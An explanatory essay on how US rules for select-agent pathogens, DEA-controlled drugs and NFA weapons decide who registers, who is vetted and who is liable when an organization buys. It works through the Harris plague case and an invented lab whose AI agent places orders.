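# Organizations or Named Individuals: Who Answers for Dual-Use Purchases

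## Who the buyer is when an institution buys a dangerous item

Universities, companies and trusts buy things that could do great harm, such as cultures of dangerous bacteria, narcotics for research and machine guns. A purchase regime is a set of rules on who may acquire such an item and under what checks. When the buyer is one person, the rules can be fairly simple, because officials check the applicant's record and prosecute that same person if something goes wrong. An institution divides those roles. A university holds the licence, a professor wants the material, an office worker sends the order, and if the material disappears, a prosecutor must decide whom to charge. Officials in the United States have dealt with this in at least three ways. They register the organization (for dangerous pathogens), register the address (for controlled drugs) or vet the people who direct the institution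 (for machine guns and similar weapons).

### Dual-use items and the point of purchase

Many of these items are dual-use, a term from export control. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is largely responsible for export control. Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the export regulations) defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as terrorism, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarizes the European Union's simpler definition as items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses.

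Domestic purchases pose the same difficulty as exports. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need a plague culture, and the vial looks the same in either case. Machine guns are only loosely dual-use, but they belong alongside pathogens and drugs here because firearms regulators had to deal explicitly with organizations as buyers.

A purchase is a useful place for a check because the seller can refuse the sale. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that this applies to synthetic DNA because an order shows what someone wants and who wants it. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene on the way to a biological attack, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. (IFP has a stake in this ranking because it is arguing for mandatory screening of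 DNA orders.) DNA orders are more promising partly because a seller can tell a good deal about a sequence's purpose from the sequence itself. An order for pipettes shows almost nothing about their purpose, so the seller has only the customer's identity to go on.

A check can block a sale (denial), deter people from ordering at all, and leave a record for investigators, which IFP calls monitoring. IFP gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The comparison only partly fits licensing regimes, whose checks are not secret, but it does show that deterrence and monitoring need a record that leads to a person. A record that a certain company bought the item may give investigators little more than a place to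 start.

Identity also matters because buyers can split their orders. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes work by Edison and colleagues on DNA fragments that a buyer could obtain from several providers. No rule covered the fragments individually, but together they corresponded to controlled agents. The review recommends combining customer verification with sequence screening and aggregation of related orders. Sellers can hardly aggregate orders without knowing who is behind them.

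These controls don't stop someone who obtains a pathogen without buying it. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports doubt among scientists that access controls would stop a person with microbiological training from isolating many dangerous pathogens from nature. The United States also has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties outside its select agent program, which covers pathogens and toxins the government lists as severe threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

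### A buyer that nobody can fingerprint

A legal entity is a company, university, partnership or similar body that the law treats as able to own and buy things and to be sued. Federal law does this partly by defining "person" broadly. In the general rules for reading Acts of Congress, as printed by the Government Publishing Office (GPO), "person" and "whoever" include corporations, partnerships and several other kinds of association as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The tax code has its own list, which adds trusts and estates. A trust is an arrangement in which someone holds property for another's benefit, and the firearms rules treat it much like a company.

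So a statute under which "no person" may do something without permission already applies to a company. The difficulty arises when the company applies for permission and has to prove its identity.

The National Firearms Act (NFA), a 1930s law on machine guns, silencers and certain other weapons, is a good example, partly because it belongs to the tax code and so applies to trusts. Under the Act every applicant must identify itself, but only an individual must supply fingerprints and a photograph. *Machineguns, Destructive Devices and Certain Other Firearms* (2016), a rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), describes how this had worked in practice. An individual sent in a recent photograph, two fingerprint cards and a certificate from a local police chief or similar official stating that nothing on file suggested it would be illegal for the applicant to have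 the weapon. A trust or company that wanted to make a weapon sent its name and address, the name and address of a principal officer or representative, and an employer identification number if it had one, but did not have to send the officer's fingerprints.

Applications from such buyers, excluding licensed dealers, rose from about 840 in 2000 to 12,600 in 2009 and 40,700 in 2012. These counts do not show how many applicants were trying to avoid a background check, but it was possible to do so. ATF described denying a trust's application after staff recognized the trust's name and the firearm from another application, which they had recently denied because the applicant was an individual barred from having guns. The trust's application might have been approved under a different name.

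There is a matching gap after something has gone wrong. Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, writes that the one point of consensus in debates over corporate punishment is that nobody can imprison a corporation, though Thomas argues that incapacitation still has a place in the criminal law of corporations. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul To Damn*, had argued for punishing both the firm and the individual who made the decision. If Coffee is right, somebody has to be able to find that individual, and recording a name before the sale is much easier than working out who it was afterwards.

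### Four questions

It helps to keep the roles apart with four questions:

1. Who holds the permission? This is the registrant, the person or organization in whose name officials grant it.
2. Whom do officials check beforehand?
3. Who must act day to day, keeping the records and the locks in order?
4. Whom does the law punish afterwards?

When a collector buys a machine gun in her own name, the questions all have the same answer. They are useful when the answers differ or when a question has no answer.

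In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris tried to buy three vials of the plague bacterium from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbial cultures. Harris had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. According to Morse, the supplier told him that only someone running an established laboratory could open an account. Harris faxed false information on a fake letterhead, giving his home address as the laboratory's, and the supplier approved the account and shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he telephoned to complain about the delay and let slip the kind of experiments he planned. Police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car.

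No law at the time prevented Harris or anyone else from acquiring plague, so he needed no permission and faced no official check. The supplier ran its own check, but on an organization that existed only on stationery. This was a crude case of a front organization, one that someone sets up or uses to hide who is really buying. Nobody had a continuing duty to look after the vials. Harris eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, so he was convicted for lying rather than for having the bacterium.

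### Three regimes

The Harris case prompted the review that produced the select agent rules. An organization now needs a certificate of registration, valid for one physical location, and must designate a Responsible Official, the individual who must ensure that the organization follows the rules. These requirements appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Registration and related security risk assessments* (text current to August 2026).

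For controlled substances, the drugs that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates, registration depends more on the address. The U.S. Code's *Persons required to register* and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Separate registrations for separate locations* both require a separate registration for each principal place of business where a company makes, distributes or dispenses them. A company with two such sites therefore needs two registrations.

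Under the firearms regime, an institutional buyer must identify the people behind it. Since July 2016, a trust or company applying for an NFA weapon has had to submit fingerprints and photographs of its responsible persons, the individuals with power to direct its policies on firearms. However, Richer (2026), in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*, reported on October 9 that the department had stopped enforcing NFA registration for silencers, short-barreled rifles and certain other guns, except for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process. Machine guns and "destructive devices" must still be registered. ATF's *Fingerprint and Photograph Requirements for Firearms Applications* also proposes to accept a copy of a photo ID in place of the photograph, and to require a fingerprint card from NFA responsible persons only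 where a background check needs one.

Even within one regime, the four questions can have four different answers. At a state university with a select agent laboratory, the university holds the certificate. The FBI does not check the university itself, because public institutions are exempt from that part of the security risk assessment (the FBI's check on those who seek registration or access). It does check the Responsible Official and, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, every individual with access to the material. The Responsible Official has the daily duties, such as applying for approval before anything on the certificate changes. The criminal statute that Morse quotes sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for "whoever" knowingly possesses a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, which could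 be a technician who had no say in the registration. The general definition of "whoever" would also cover a private company, though a company could only be fined.

### An invented company

Larkmoor Labs, an invented company, has a laboratory in one county and an office with a storeroom in another. Its sole owner seldom visits. A laboratory head decides which experiments to run, and so what the company needs to buy. A purchasing clerk in the office manages the supplier accounts and used to place every order by hand. Larkmoor now also uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. The agent monitors the stock records, compares suppliers, and fills in and sends the order forms.

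Suppose the laboratory runs low on a controlled sedative for its animal work, and the agent orders more for delivery to the storeroom, where most parcels go. The first question is whether Larkmoor's DEA registration covers that building or only the one across the county line. For a listed toxin, Larkmoor would need a certificate for that toxin at that place, and the person who opens the box would need approval to handle it. If Larkmoor also tested body armour and wanted a machine gun, ATF would ask who directs the company's firearms policy, probably the owner and possibly the laboratory head. The clerk, who used to handle every order, need not be vetted for the toxin or the gun unless the clerk directs policy or has access to the material.

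The agent changes this old problem because no person has to place the order. Until now, a company has always needed someone to do that, and an employer could train that person and a prosecutor could question them, even when the permission belonged to the company. The agent does the clerk's task but is not an employee. It has no criminal record for the FBI to search, and it cannot be imprisoned. Nor is it a legal person, as Larkmoor is. The general federal definition of "person" covers companies and individuals, and the tax code adds trusts and estates, but neither includes software. That may not settle the matter, since the general definition is not exhaustive and can vary with context, but neither definition gives a reason to treat a program as a buyer. When the agent sends an order, then, the buyer is presumably Larkmoor. It is much less clear whether the owner, the laboratory head or the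 clerk must also answer for an order that none of them placed.

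## The organization as registrant: select agents

The select agent rules start by giving permission to the institution, which is the obvious course when the buyer of a dangerous toxin is Larkmoor and not anyone who works there. Unless the institution has a certificate of registration, nobody there may possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin. But the FBI also checks, by name, the people who can get at the material and, at most private institutions, the people who run the work. It is therefore rather misleading to call this a regime for organizations, since that describes the certificate but not the checks on individuals.

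### What the certificate covers

Congress set up the present system in 2002, the year after the anthrax attacks. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the agents and register whoever holds them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs this program. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs a matching one for agents that threaten animals and plants. A final rule from APHIS (2005) and a companion rule from CDC aligned the two sets of requirements so that a laboratory can deal with a single agency on most matters. CDC's rules appear in *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations (text current to August 18, 2026).

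Almost any organization can be an "entity" under these rules, from a federal agency to a sole proprietorship. An individual can also register, and then serves as the Responsible Official too, but this seems rare. CDC's proposed rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (January 2024) counts 236 registered entities: 84 academic, 67 state, 42 commercial, 30 federal and 13 private.

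The certificate is much narrower than a general licence. It lists the agents, the activities the institution may carry out with them, the permitted locations, and the people authorized to have access. It covers one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, as long as the Responsible Official can do the job there. Because this depends more on how far one person can supervise than on the street address, neighbouring buildings on a campus could share a certificate, but Larkmoor's laboratory and its storeroom in another county probably couldn't.

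A certificate lasts at most three years. The institution must meet the rules for every agent listed on it, even agents it does not currently have, because registration allows it to take possession at any time.

Buying a select agent from a supplier counts as a transfer, which needs its own authorization. Under the 2005 rules, an authorization lasts 30 days and ends immediately if either party's certificate changes. The U.S. Code also makes it a crime to transfer a select agent to anyone the sender has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. A supplier that received Larry Wayne Harris's fax today therefore could not rely on the letterhead.

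Small amounts of toxin are an exception. A laboratory needs no certificate if the total under one principal investigator's control stays below a set limit, which is 500 milligrams for tetrodotoxin (pufferfish poison). The limit applies to each principal investigator, the individual whom the entity designates to direct a project, rather than to the institution. The supplier must record the recipient's identity, institution, contact details and claimed legitimate need, but the FBI does not check anyone. Harris's supplier was in a similar position in 1995, except that suppliers now have a legal duty to look into the buyer and report suspicious activity.

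### Who owns or controls the buyer

Before an institution gets its certificate, three parties must normally pass a security risk assessment: the institution itself, its Responsible Official, and any individual who "owns or controls" the institution. The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services Division does the checking, and HHS or the Agriculture Department decides on the result. The definition of owning or controlling, in section 73.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, depends on the kind of institution:

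- At a private institution of higher education, an individual owns or controls it if he or she is in a managerial or executive capacity with regard to its select agents, or with regard to the people who have access to them.
- At any other entity, the same management test applies, but there is also an ownership test. An individual who owns 50 percent or more of the entity, or holds 50 percent or more of its voting stock, counts even without any managerial role.

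According to a footnote in FindLaw's copy of the section, more than one individual may meet these conditions. Two equal partners would both need an assessment, but three partners with a third each would not unless they also managed the work.

"Institution of higher education" includes any organization that qualifies as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so a nonprofit research institute with no students is subject only to the management test. This makes some sense, because a charity has no shareholders to whom an ownership test could apply.

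The management test probably covers more people, but exactly whom it covers is unclear because the rules do not define "managerial or executive capacity". A research director who supervises the laboratory head presumably meets it. A finance director who approves the laboratory's budget along with everyone else's presumably doesn't, even though cutting off the money would also stop the work.

It is less clear what the FBI can learn about the institution itself. Under the 2002 statute, the Attorney General searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to see whether the institution is a "restricted person" or is under suspicion of, for example, involvement with terrorists. But the criminal code defines a restricted person as an individual, and most of the grounds, such as being a fugitive or having a dishonorable discharge, make no sense for a company. Section 73.8 does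 allow officials to refuse an entity that falls within one of the categories, and a corporate conviction might count. Even so, a company formed last month will have a clean record. Searching the institution's name could catch a front organization that investigators already know about, but the checks on its owner and managers are more likely to catch a new one.

The exemption for public institutions covers federal, state and local agencies, including public accredited academic institutions, and section 73.7 extends it to anyone who owns or controls them. The statute lets the Secretary exempt "governmental agencies", so a state university evidently counts as one under the rule. The 97 federal and state entities in CDC's count should qualify, as should any of the 84 academic entities that are public. At least two-fifths of registrants should therefore be exempt from the check on the organization.

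The exemption is easy to defend for the entity itself, because nobody sets up a state university as a front, but it is harder to defend for managers. A vice president who supervises a laboratory head has much the same influence at a public university as at a private one, yet a vice president without access to the material needs an FBI check only at the private university.

### The Responsible Official

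The exemption does not extend to the Responsible Official, whom the entity must designate "with the authority and control to ensure compliance". Under section 73.9, the official must be able to act on the entity's behalf, have a physical presence at the site (a telephone or video link is not enough), and ensure that inspections take place every year and that any faults found are corrected. An entity may name alternates to cover absences.

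If the official leaves, the organization must notify CDC or APHIS immediately, and it may keep its select agents only if it appoints a replacement who has passed the FBI check. The organization holds the permission but can use it only while an approved individual is in the post.

Since 2017, program policy has also barred anyone from being the Responsible Official at more than one registered entity. CDC based this on the requirement that the official be physically present. The policy also stops a consultant from being the named official for a dozen laboratories without visiting any of them.

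CDC's 2024 proposal offers some evidence of why an organization makes a useful registrant, and of how this can fail. Since the regulations took effect in 2003, CDC and APHIS have received at least 100 reports of select agents that an institution "discovered" in its possession without being registered for them. Many were left over from the studies of people who had since departed, and nobody had taken over their samples. Some labels carried obsolete pathogen names. The institution is still there to answer for these samples, whereas nobody would have been in charge of them if the permission had belonged to the departed scientist. But the institution had been holding them, sometimes for decades, without anyone there knowing. The current rules address this by requiring an audit of the select agents in long-term storage under a principal investigator's control whenever that investigator arrives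 or departs.

### Checking people by name

Even at a registered institution, each person needs individual approval before having access to a select agent. Under section 73.10, a registrant may not give someone access, and that person may not access the agent, until HHS or the Agriculture Department has approved the person after an FBI check. "Access" includes both possession and the ability to gain possession, so a technician who has the freezer code but has never opened the freezer needs approval.

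The process begins with the institution, which decides who has a legitimate need to handle the agent and submits their names. The FBI does not second-guess the need. It searches its databases for the sole purpose of finding out whether the person falls into one of the categories that Congress laid down. The U.S. Code defines a restricted person as an individual who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
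- has a conviction for such a crime;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses any controlled substance;
- is in the United States illegally;
- has, in the statute's old-fashioned language, "been adjudicated as a mental defective", or has been committed to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that the State Department has found to support terrorism repeatedly, unless a lawful permanent resident, or acts for the government of such a country;
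- has a dishonorable discharge from the armed services; or
- belongs to a terrorist organization, acts for one, or is under its direction or control.

Officials must refuse access to anyone on this list. They may also refuse or limit access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of a terrorism offence, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power. They may do the same if it is necessary to protect public health and safety. The rules on registration are less strict. If an owner or Responsible Official is a restricted person, officials "may" refuse to register the institution, but they do not have to.

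Two of the grounds cover people who act for someone else, so they are the closest the individual check comes to a test for front buyers. The weakness of the whole list is that a database contains only what somebody has recorded. It will usually include a felony conviction, but not a technician's drug use if no police officer or court ever came across it.

The rules are stricter for Tier 1 agents, such as anthrax and plague, which CDC and APHIS designate as presenting the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the most serious consequences. An institution that holds one must itself assess each person's suitability before giving them access, and must keep monitoring them afterwards, partly through staff reports on themselves and each other. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance. The extra checks for more dangerous agents therefore apply to the people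 inside the institution, while the check on the institution's name stays the same.

An individual's approval, like the certificate, lasts up to three years. An approved scientist can ask for it to carry over to another registered laboratory for a visit. Someone without approval can clean or repair the laboratory, but an approved person has to escort them the whole time if the work could bring them within reach of an agent.

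### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The provisions on who registers and whom the FBI checks have hardly changed. The ownership tests, the exemption for public institutions and the one-location rule took their present form in 2005, and sections 73.7, 73.9 and 73.10 were last amended in January 2017.

CDC's January 2024 proposal would have changed the first two of these, though mostly in wording. The most relevant change here would have written the one-entity limit on Responsible Officials into the regulation. CDC's final rule of December 2024, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), which has the same title as the proposal, adopted only the changes to the list of agents and left the rest for "a separate regulatory action". According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), those changes took effect on January 16, 2025.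 They removed five agents from the HHS and Agriculture Department lists, including three *Brucella* species, and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1.

As of August 2026, sections 73.7 and 73.9 contained none of the proposed edits. The only later step was a CDC notice on September 8 about a new form for reporting discovered agents, with comments open until November 9. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of the notice, mentions no change to who must pass a check.

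### Larkmoor as a company and as a public university

Suppose Larkmoor wants more of a listed toxin than the excluded amount and names its biosafety manager as Responsible Official. Its research director supervises the laboratory head from the office and cannot open the freezer. Now suppose the same laboratory belongs to a state university, where a vice president for research does the director's job.

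| Does the FBI check this party? | Private company | Public university |
|---|---|---|
| The institution | Yes | No, exempt |
| Responsible Official | Yes | Yes |
| Sole owner | Yes, under the ownership test | No such person |
| Research director or vice president, without access | Yes, under the management test | No, exempt |
| Laboratory head, with access | Yes, as a manager and for access | Yes, for access only |
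| Technician who handles the toxin | Yes, for access | Yes, for access |
| Purchasing clerk, without access | No | No |

At the company, a laboratory head who gave up the freezer code and directed every experiment from a desk would still need an assessment as a manager, but at the public university the same head would not be checked at all. A private university would be treated more like the company. The FBI would check the university itself and the vice president, but there would be no ownership test.

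The FBI does not check the clerk in either version, because sending an order is not access. It does not check the AI agent that took over the clerk's work either, both for that reason and because only an individual can apply for access approval. The rules apply to the order mainly through the certificate and the transfer authorization.

### An official who cannot stop the laboratory head

Suppose instead that the university names a junior safety officer as its Responsible Official. The laboratory head, who brings in most of the department's grants, starts using the toxin in a room that is not on the certificate. The officer objects, but the head keeps using it there.

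Under the rules' definition, this officer should never have held the post, because she lacks the authority and control it requires. The fault lies first with the university, which chose her, and officials can suspend or revoke its registration for failing to meet the requirements. The officer could also be held responsible, because her duty is to ensure compliance and the rules make no exception for an official who tried to and was overruled.

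The Responsible Official does have some leverage. Only she can apply to amend the certificate, so the head cannot make the new room lawful without her. She must also give staff the contact details for two Inspector General hotlines, which a technician could use to report the head anonymously. She still cannot take away the head's access unless the university backs her.

The FBI check covers the Responsible Official's criminal record but not the official's rank, so it can't show whether the official has real authority. An inspector might notice a lack of authority, and the agencies can require an inspection before they issue a certificate, but the rules contain no test for it. The university could solve the problem by giving the post to the laboratory head, which section 73.9 doesn't forbid, but the head would then be responsible for policing his own work. The regime depends heavily on the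 Responsible Official having real power, and the agencies mostly have to rely on the institution's assurance that the official does.

### An owner who never enters the building

Larkmoor's sole owner needs an FBI check even if she never enters the laboratory and has no access to the toxin, because the ownership test depends on her shares. If she has an old felony conviction, officials may refuse the company a certificate.

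The owner can replace the laboratory head and the Responsible Official whenever she likes, so checking only them would leave out the person with the most power over both. Once she has passed, though, she has no further duties under the rules. Other people are responsible for the inspections, the records and the reports to CDC.

The ownership test is also rather mechanical. If she sold just over half of her shares to many small investors and did not manage the toxin work, she would no longer count as owning or controlling Larkmoor, though in practice she might still choose its directors. Section 73.7 covers an individual who owns half or more of the entity, but it has no provision for someone who owns it through a holding company. On a literal reading, the FBI would check that person only if he or she also managed the select agent work.

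## The registered address: controlled substances

Larkmoor's owner has to pass an FBI check before her company can hold a regulated amount of a listed toxin. If the company wants a controlled sedative instead, she does not have to register. The eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* (text current to July 20, 2026) requires DEA registration only for those who actually make, distribute, dispense, import or export the drugs, and gives a stockholder and a parent corporation as examples of those who don't need it. DEA can still demand further information from an applicant, but registration depends mainly on what happens at a particular address.

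### Which addresses need a registration

Section 822(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code requires a separate registration for each principal place of business or professional practice. Under section 1301.12 of the regulations, each such place must be at "one general physical location". The rule also applies to research. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that DEA has historically required a registration for each such place involved in a study, even when all the investigators were collaborating.

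Neither provision gives a distance at which two buildings become two locations. Section 1301.12 is more helpful about places that do not count, which include:

- a warehouse that stores drugs for a registrant, unless it sends them directly to a registered location other than the one they came from, or to someone who need not register;
- an office where a registrant's agents make or supervise sales, if it fills no orders and has no stock beyond samples and display items; and
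- an office where a practitioner who is registered elsewhere in the same state writes prescriptions but keeps no supplies.

An address needs a registration because of the drugs there, wherever people make the decisions about them. A sales manager whose office needs no registration can therefore agree to ship a million tablets, and a doctor in another such office can decide who gets opioids.

DEA also requires separate registrations for different activities, such as distribution and research. Research with Schedule I drugs needs a separate registration from research with drugs in Schedules II to V. (The schedules are five lists of controlled substances, and Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, has the strictest controls.) One certificate normally covers one registrant doing one kind of work in one place.

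### What an address is good for

DEA may inspect the premises of anyone who holds a registration or applies for one. An inspector who has a street address can check the locks, count the stock and compare it with the records. Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria in 1995, gave his home address as that of his laboratory, and a visit would have exposed him. But DEA does not have to inspect every applicant, so a false address could still get through.

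Separate registrations also let DEA close one site and leave the rest open. A new pharmacy can support its application with a sworn statement in which the signer acknowledges that DEA may suspend the registration "for this store" if any of the information is false. This threat is probably more credible than a threat to close a whole chain, because officials would hesitate to cut off patients who had nothing to do with the problem.

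Someone who buys a registered building does not automatically get the seller's DEA registration. According to FindLaw's copy of section 822 (current to January 2024), a registration ends when the registrant dies, ceases to exist legally or stops doing business, and the registrant cannot transfer it without DEA's written consent. Someone who buys the company's shares is presumably in a better position, because the company remains the same registrant and stockholders need not register.

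The registration does not identify the person who decides to buy. An officer of the company must sign the application, or give someone else a power of attorney to sign it, so DEA has a name on file. But that officer may have nothing to do with any later order.

The regulations do require a name in two special cases where DEA cannot rely on an address. Doctors employed by a hospital can prescribe under its registration, but the hospital must give each of them a code to add after its registration number. It must also keep a list of the codes that police and other registrants can consult, so a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can find out who wrote it. The other case is a ship, which has no fixed address. If the owner employs no medical officer, or the officer is out of reach, the ship's master or first officer may buy controlled drugs without being registered. That person must go to the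 seller's premises, show identification and present a signed requisition, and the seller must send DEA a copy of the sale record.

### The registrant and its employees

A registrant can be a company or an individual, so Larkmoor could apply in its own name or the laboratory head could apply as a researcher. Either way, the ordinary application for a Schedule I drug names a scientist, because it must include a research protocol with the investigator's name, qualifications and institution. The protocol must also state the location of the research and the amount of the drug. The Department of Health and Human Services then judges the applicant's competence and the merit of the research.

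Most of the people who handle the drugs never register. The regulations exempt any agent or employee of a registrant who is acting in the usual course of business or employment. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for the registrant, and the wording is much older than AI agents.) Otherwise, every technician who fills a syringe and every worker who unpacks a box would need a certificate. Larkmoor's technicians can therefore work with the sedative without DEA approving them by name, although the FBI would have to check them before they could handle a listed toxin. A technician who took the sedative home to sell would no longer be acting in the usual course of employment and would presumably lose the exemption.

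The exemption fits poorly when the laboratory head holds the registration personally, because the other scientists work for Larkmoor, not for the head. Congress addressed this in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act), which became law on July 16, 2025, and lets an employee of a research institution work under a colleague's registration for drugs in the same schedule. The registered colleague must send DEA the employee's name, job title and employer, authorize the work, and accept that the employee's acts will count as the colleague's own if DEA moves to suspend or revoke the registration. DEA then has 30 days to refuse. DEA may therefore learn more names when a scientist holds the registration than when the company does.

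### The complaint about duplication

A laboratory that studies both Schedule I and Schedule II drugs at three separate locations would need six research registrations under the old rule, which would cost $1,776 a year at $296 each. This is not much for a large institution, and state-run ones are exempt from the fee. (Manufacturers pay $3,699 a year for each registration.) The time is probably the greater burden, since each registration must be renewed every year and may bring another inspection. In a 2026 letter to the acting Attorney General, which appears in Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*, three senators asked what DEA was doing to eliminate repeated site inspections and multiple registrations within one institution or locality.

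DEA defends the rule in *Registering Emergency Medical Services Agencies* (2026). It argues that separate registrations let it ensure that the drugs at each location are not at unnecessary risk of diversion, meaning theft or other leakage into illegal use. It gives no figures there for how much diversion the rule prevents.

The defence is more convincing for sites that are run separately. Two clinics in different towns have different staff and locks, so an inspector who has seen one knows little about the other. But two laboratories on neighbouring streets may share a manager, a safe and records, in which case a second registration adds mostly paperwork. Congress has now relaxed the rule for research and for ambulances, but it based the limits on city, county and state borders, which are only a rough guide to which sites share management, storage and records.

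### Several research sites in one city or county

Under the HALT Fentanyl Act, a researcher can use a single registration for several sites if they are all in the same city or county and the same institution controls them. The researcher must notify DEA of each site before doing research or storing or administering the drug there. The Act does not require DEA to approve each site, and it sets no waiting period after notice. It also allows DEA to regulate deliveries, storage and records at the additional sites, since the registration is no longer tied to one set of premises.

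DEA apparently has not issued its rules, which the Act required by January 16, 2026. In February BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide from a group that campaigns for the reforms, reported that DEA had missed the deadline and had published nothing on how or where to send the notices. The senators asked for answers by July 31. As of July 20 the regulation on separate locations contained no HALT provision. A list of new actions from DEA (2026), covering June 8 to December 2, includes no such rule either, but the list is incomplete, since it omits DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a rule on online prescribing due for publication on December 2.

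The Act applies even without the rules, because Congress made its amendments effective on the day it became law. A university can therefore write to DEA, list its sites and rely on one registration, but it may have only a copy of its own letter to show a cautious supplier. *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026), from the advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), reports that some of the group's members tried another of the Act's notice procedures, a faster route into Schedule I research, and got no help. One researcher quoted in SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* never had a reply to the notice and found local DEA officers largely unfamiliar with the law. The researcher had sensibly filed a standard application at the same time.

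### One registration per state for ambulance services

Emergency medical services agencies, which run ambulances, carry drugs such as morphine and fentanyl and often keep them at several stations. A 2017 law required DEA to let an agency choose a single registration for each state where it administers controlled substances. DEA proposed its rule in 2020 and published the final version in February 2026, effective March 9. The final rule came more than eight years after the law, so the delay over HALT is not unusual.

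An agency with a state-wide registration can deliver drugs to its unregistered stations if it gives DEA each station's name and address at least 30 days before the first delivery. Each station must be an enclosed structure that the agency actively and primarily uses, which rules out a paramedic's apartment. DEA first proposed that stations must also house ambulances, but dropped this requirement after commenters pointed out that some agencies use central supply buildings where no ambulance is kept. It refused to drop the requirement to report stations because it wanted its investigators to be able to identify them easily.

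Both relaxations still require a record of addresses but no longer require separate permission for each one. This saves paperwork but makes enforcement less precise. If drugs keep disappearing from one station out of twenty, DEA has no registration for that station alone to revoke. It would presumably have to threaten the agency's registration for the whole state or settle for a milder measure.

### Larkmoor's storeroom across the county line

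Larkmoor's AI agent has ordered the sedative for delivery to the storeroom. If the company has a research registration for its laboratory in the next county, the HALT provision probably does not help, because the two buildings are in different counties. It might help if both were in one city that spans the two counties, as New York City spans several.

Larkmoor could argue that its research occurs entirely at the laboratory and that it need only notify DEA of the storeroom. The Act's limit to one city or county applies to the sites where the research "occurs", and the Act mentions storage only in the parts about notifying DEA and about the rules that DEA may issue. BrainFutures takes the stricter view that sites in different cities or counties still need separate registrations. Until DEA issues its rules, a company that relied on the looser reading would take a considerable risk.

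The warehouse exception might help, depending on the route. If the laboratory received the sedative, sent the surplus to the storeroom and took it back when needed, the storeroom would look like an exempt warehouse. But here the supplier would ship straight to the storeroom, which would then send the drug to a registered location other than the one it came from. Larkmoor might argue that moving stock between its own buildings is not distribution. However, DEA specified in the ambulance rule that an agency's deliveries to its own stations do not count as distribution, which it would hardly have needed to do if internal deliveries never counted.

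The easy solution is to change the delivery address to the laboratory's. Otherwise, Larkmoor should register the storeroom. If the same storeroom were a few miles away, in the laboratory's county, notifying DEA would be enough. The distinction is arbitrary, but a supplier can check it by comparing the delivery address with the one on the certificate, without knowing whether a clerk or an AI agent chose where to deliver.

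### An order from a distant server

If the agent runs on a rented server in another state and has the order shipped to the registered address, the server's location needs no registration, because nobody makes, distributes or dispenses drugs there. A clerk's home wouldn't need registration either if the clerk placed the order from there.

Registering the address helps protect against theft. If a thief took over Larkmoor's supplier account from abroad and ordered more sedative, the drug would still go to the laboratory unless the thief could also get the supplier to accept a different address. Registration would not protect against a thief with an accomplice at the laboratory, or against an honest mistake about quantity. If someone set the agent to reorder ten times too much, every delivery would still go to a registered building, and the registration would not show investigators who chose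 the setting.

DEA has recently had to regulate another kind of remote decision, online prescribing. Under its telemedicine rule, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, practitioners need a special registration to prescribe controlled drugs online to patients they have never examined in person. They also generally need a further DEA registration for every state where those patients are. This ties a remote decision to a named practitioner as well as to a place. DEA has dropped, for now, the idea of registering the telemedicine platforms themselves. The registration rules have no similar requirement for a purchase order sent from a server, although drugs in Schedules I and II also require an official order form.

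## The people who direct the buyer: firearms and explosives

A DEA registration records where Larkmoor's sedative will be, but it need not identify the person who decides to buy it. Under the National Firearms Act (NFA) rules, by contrast, when a company or trust applies for a machine gun, ATF asks which individuals control what the applicant does with firearms and checks each of them. ATF has done this only since rule 41F took effect on July 13, 2016.

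### A petition from the gun trade

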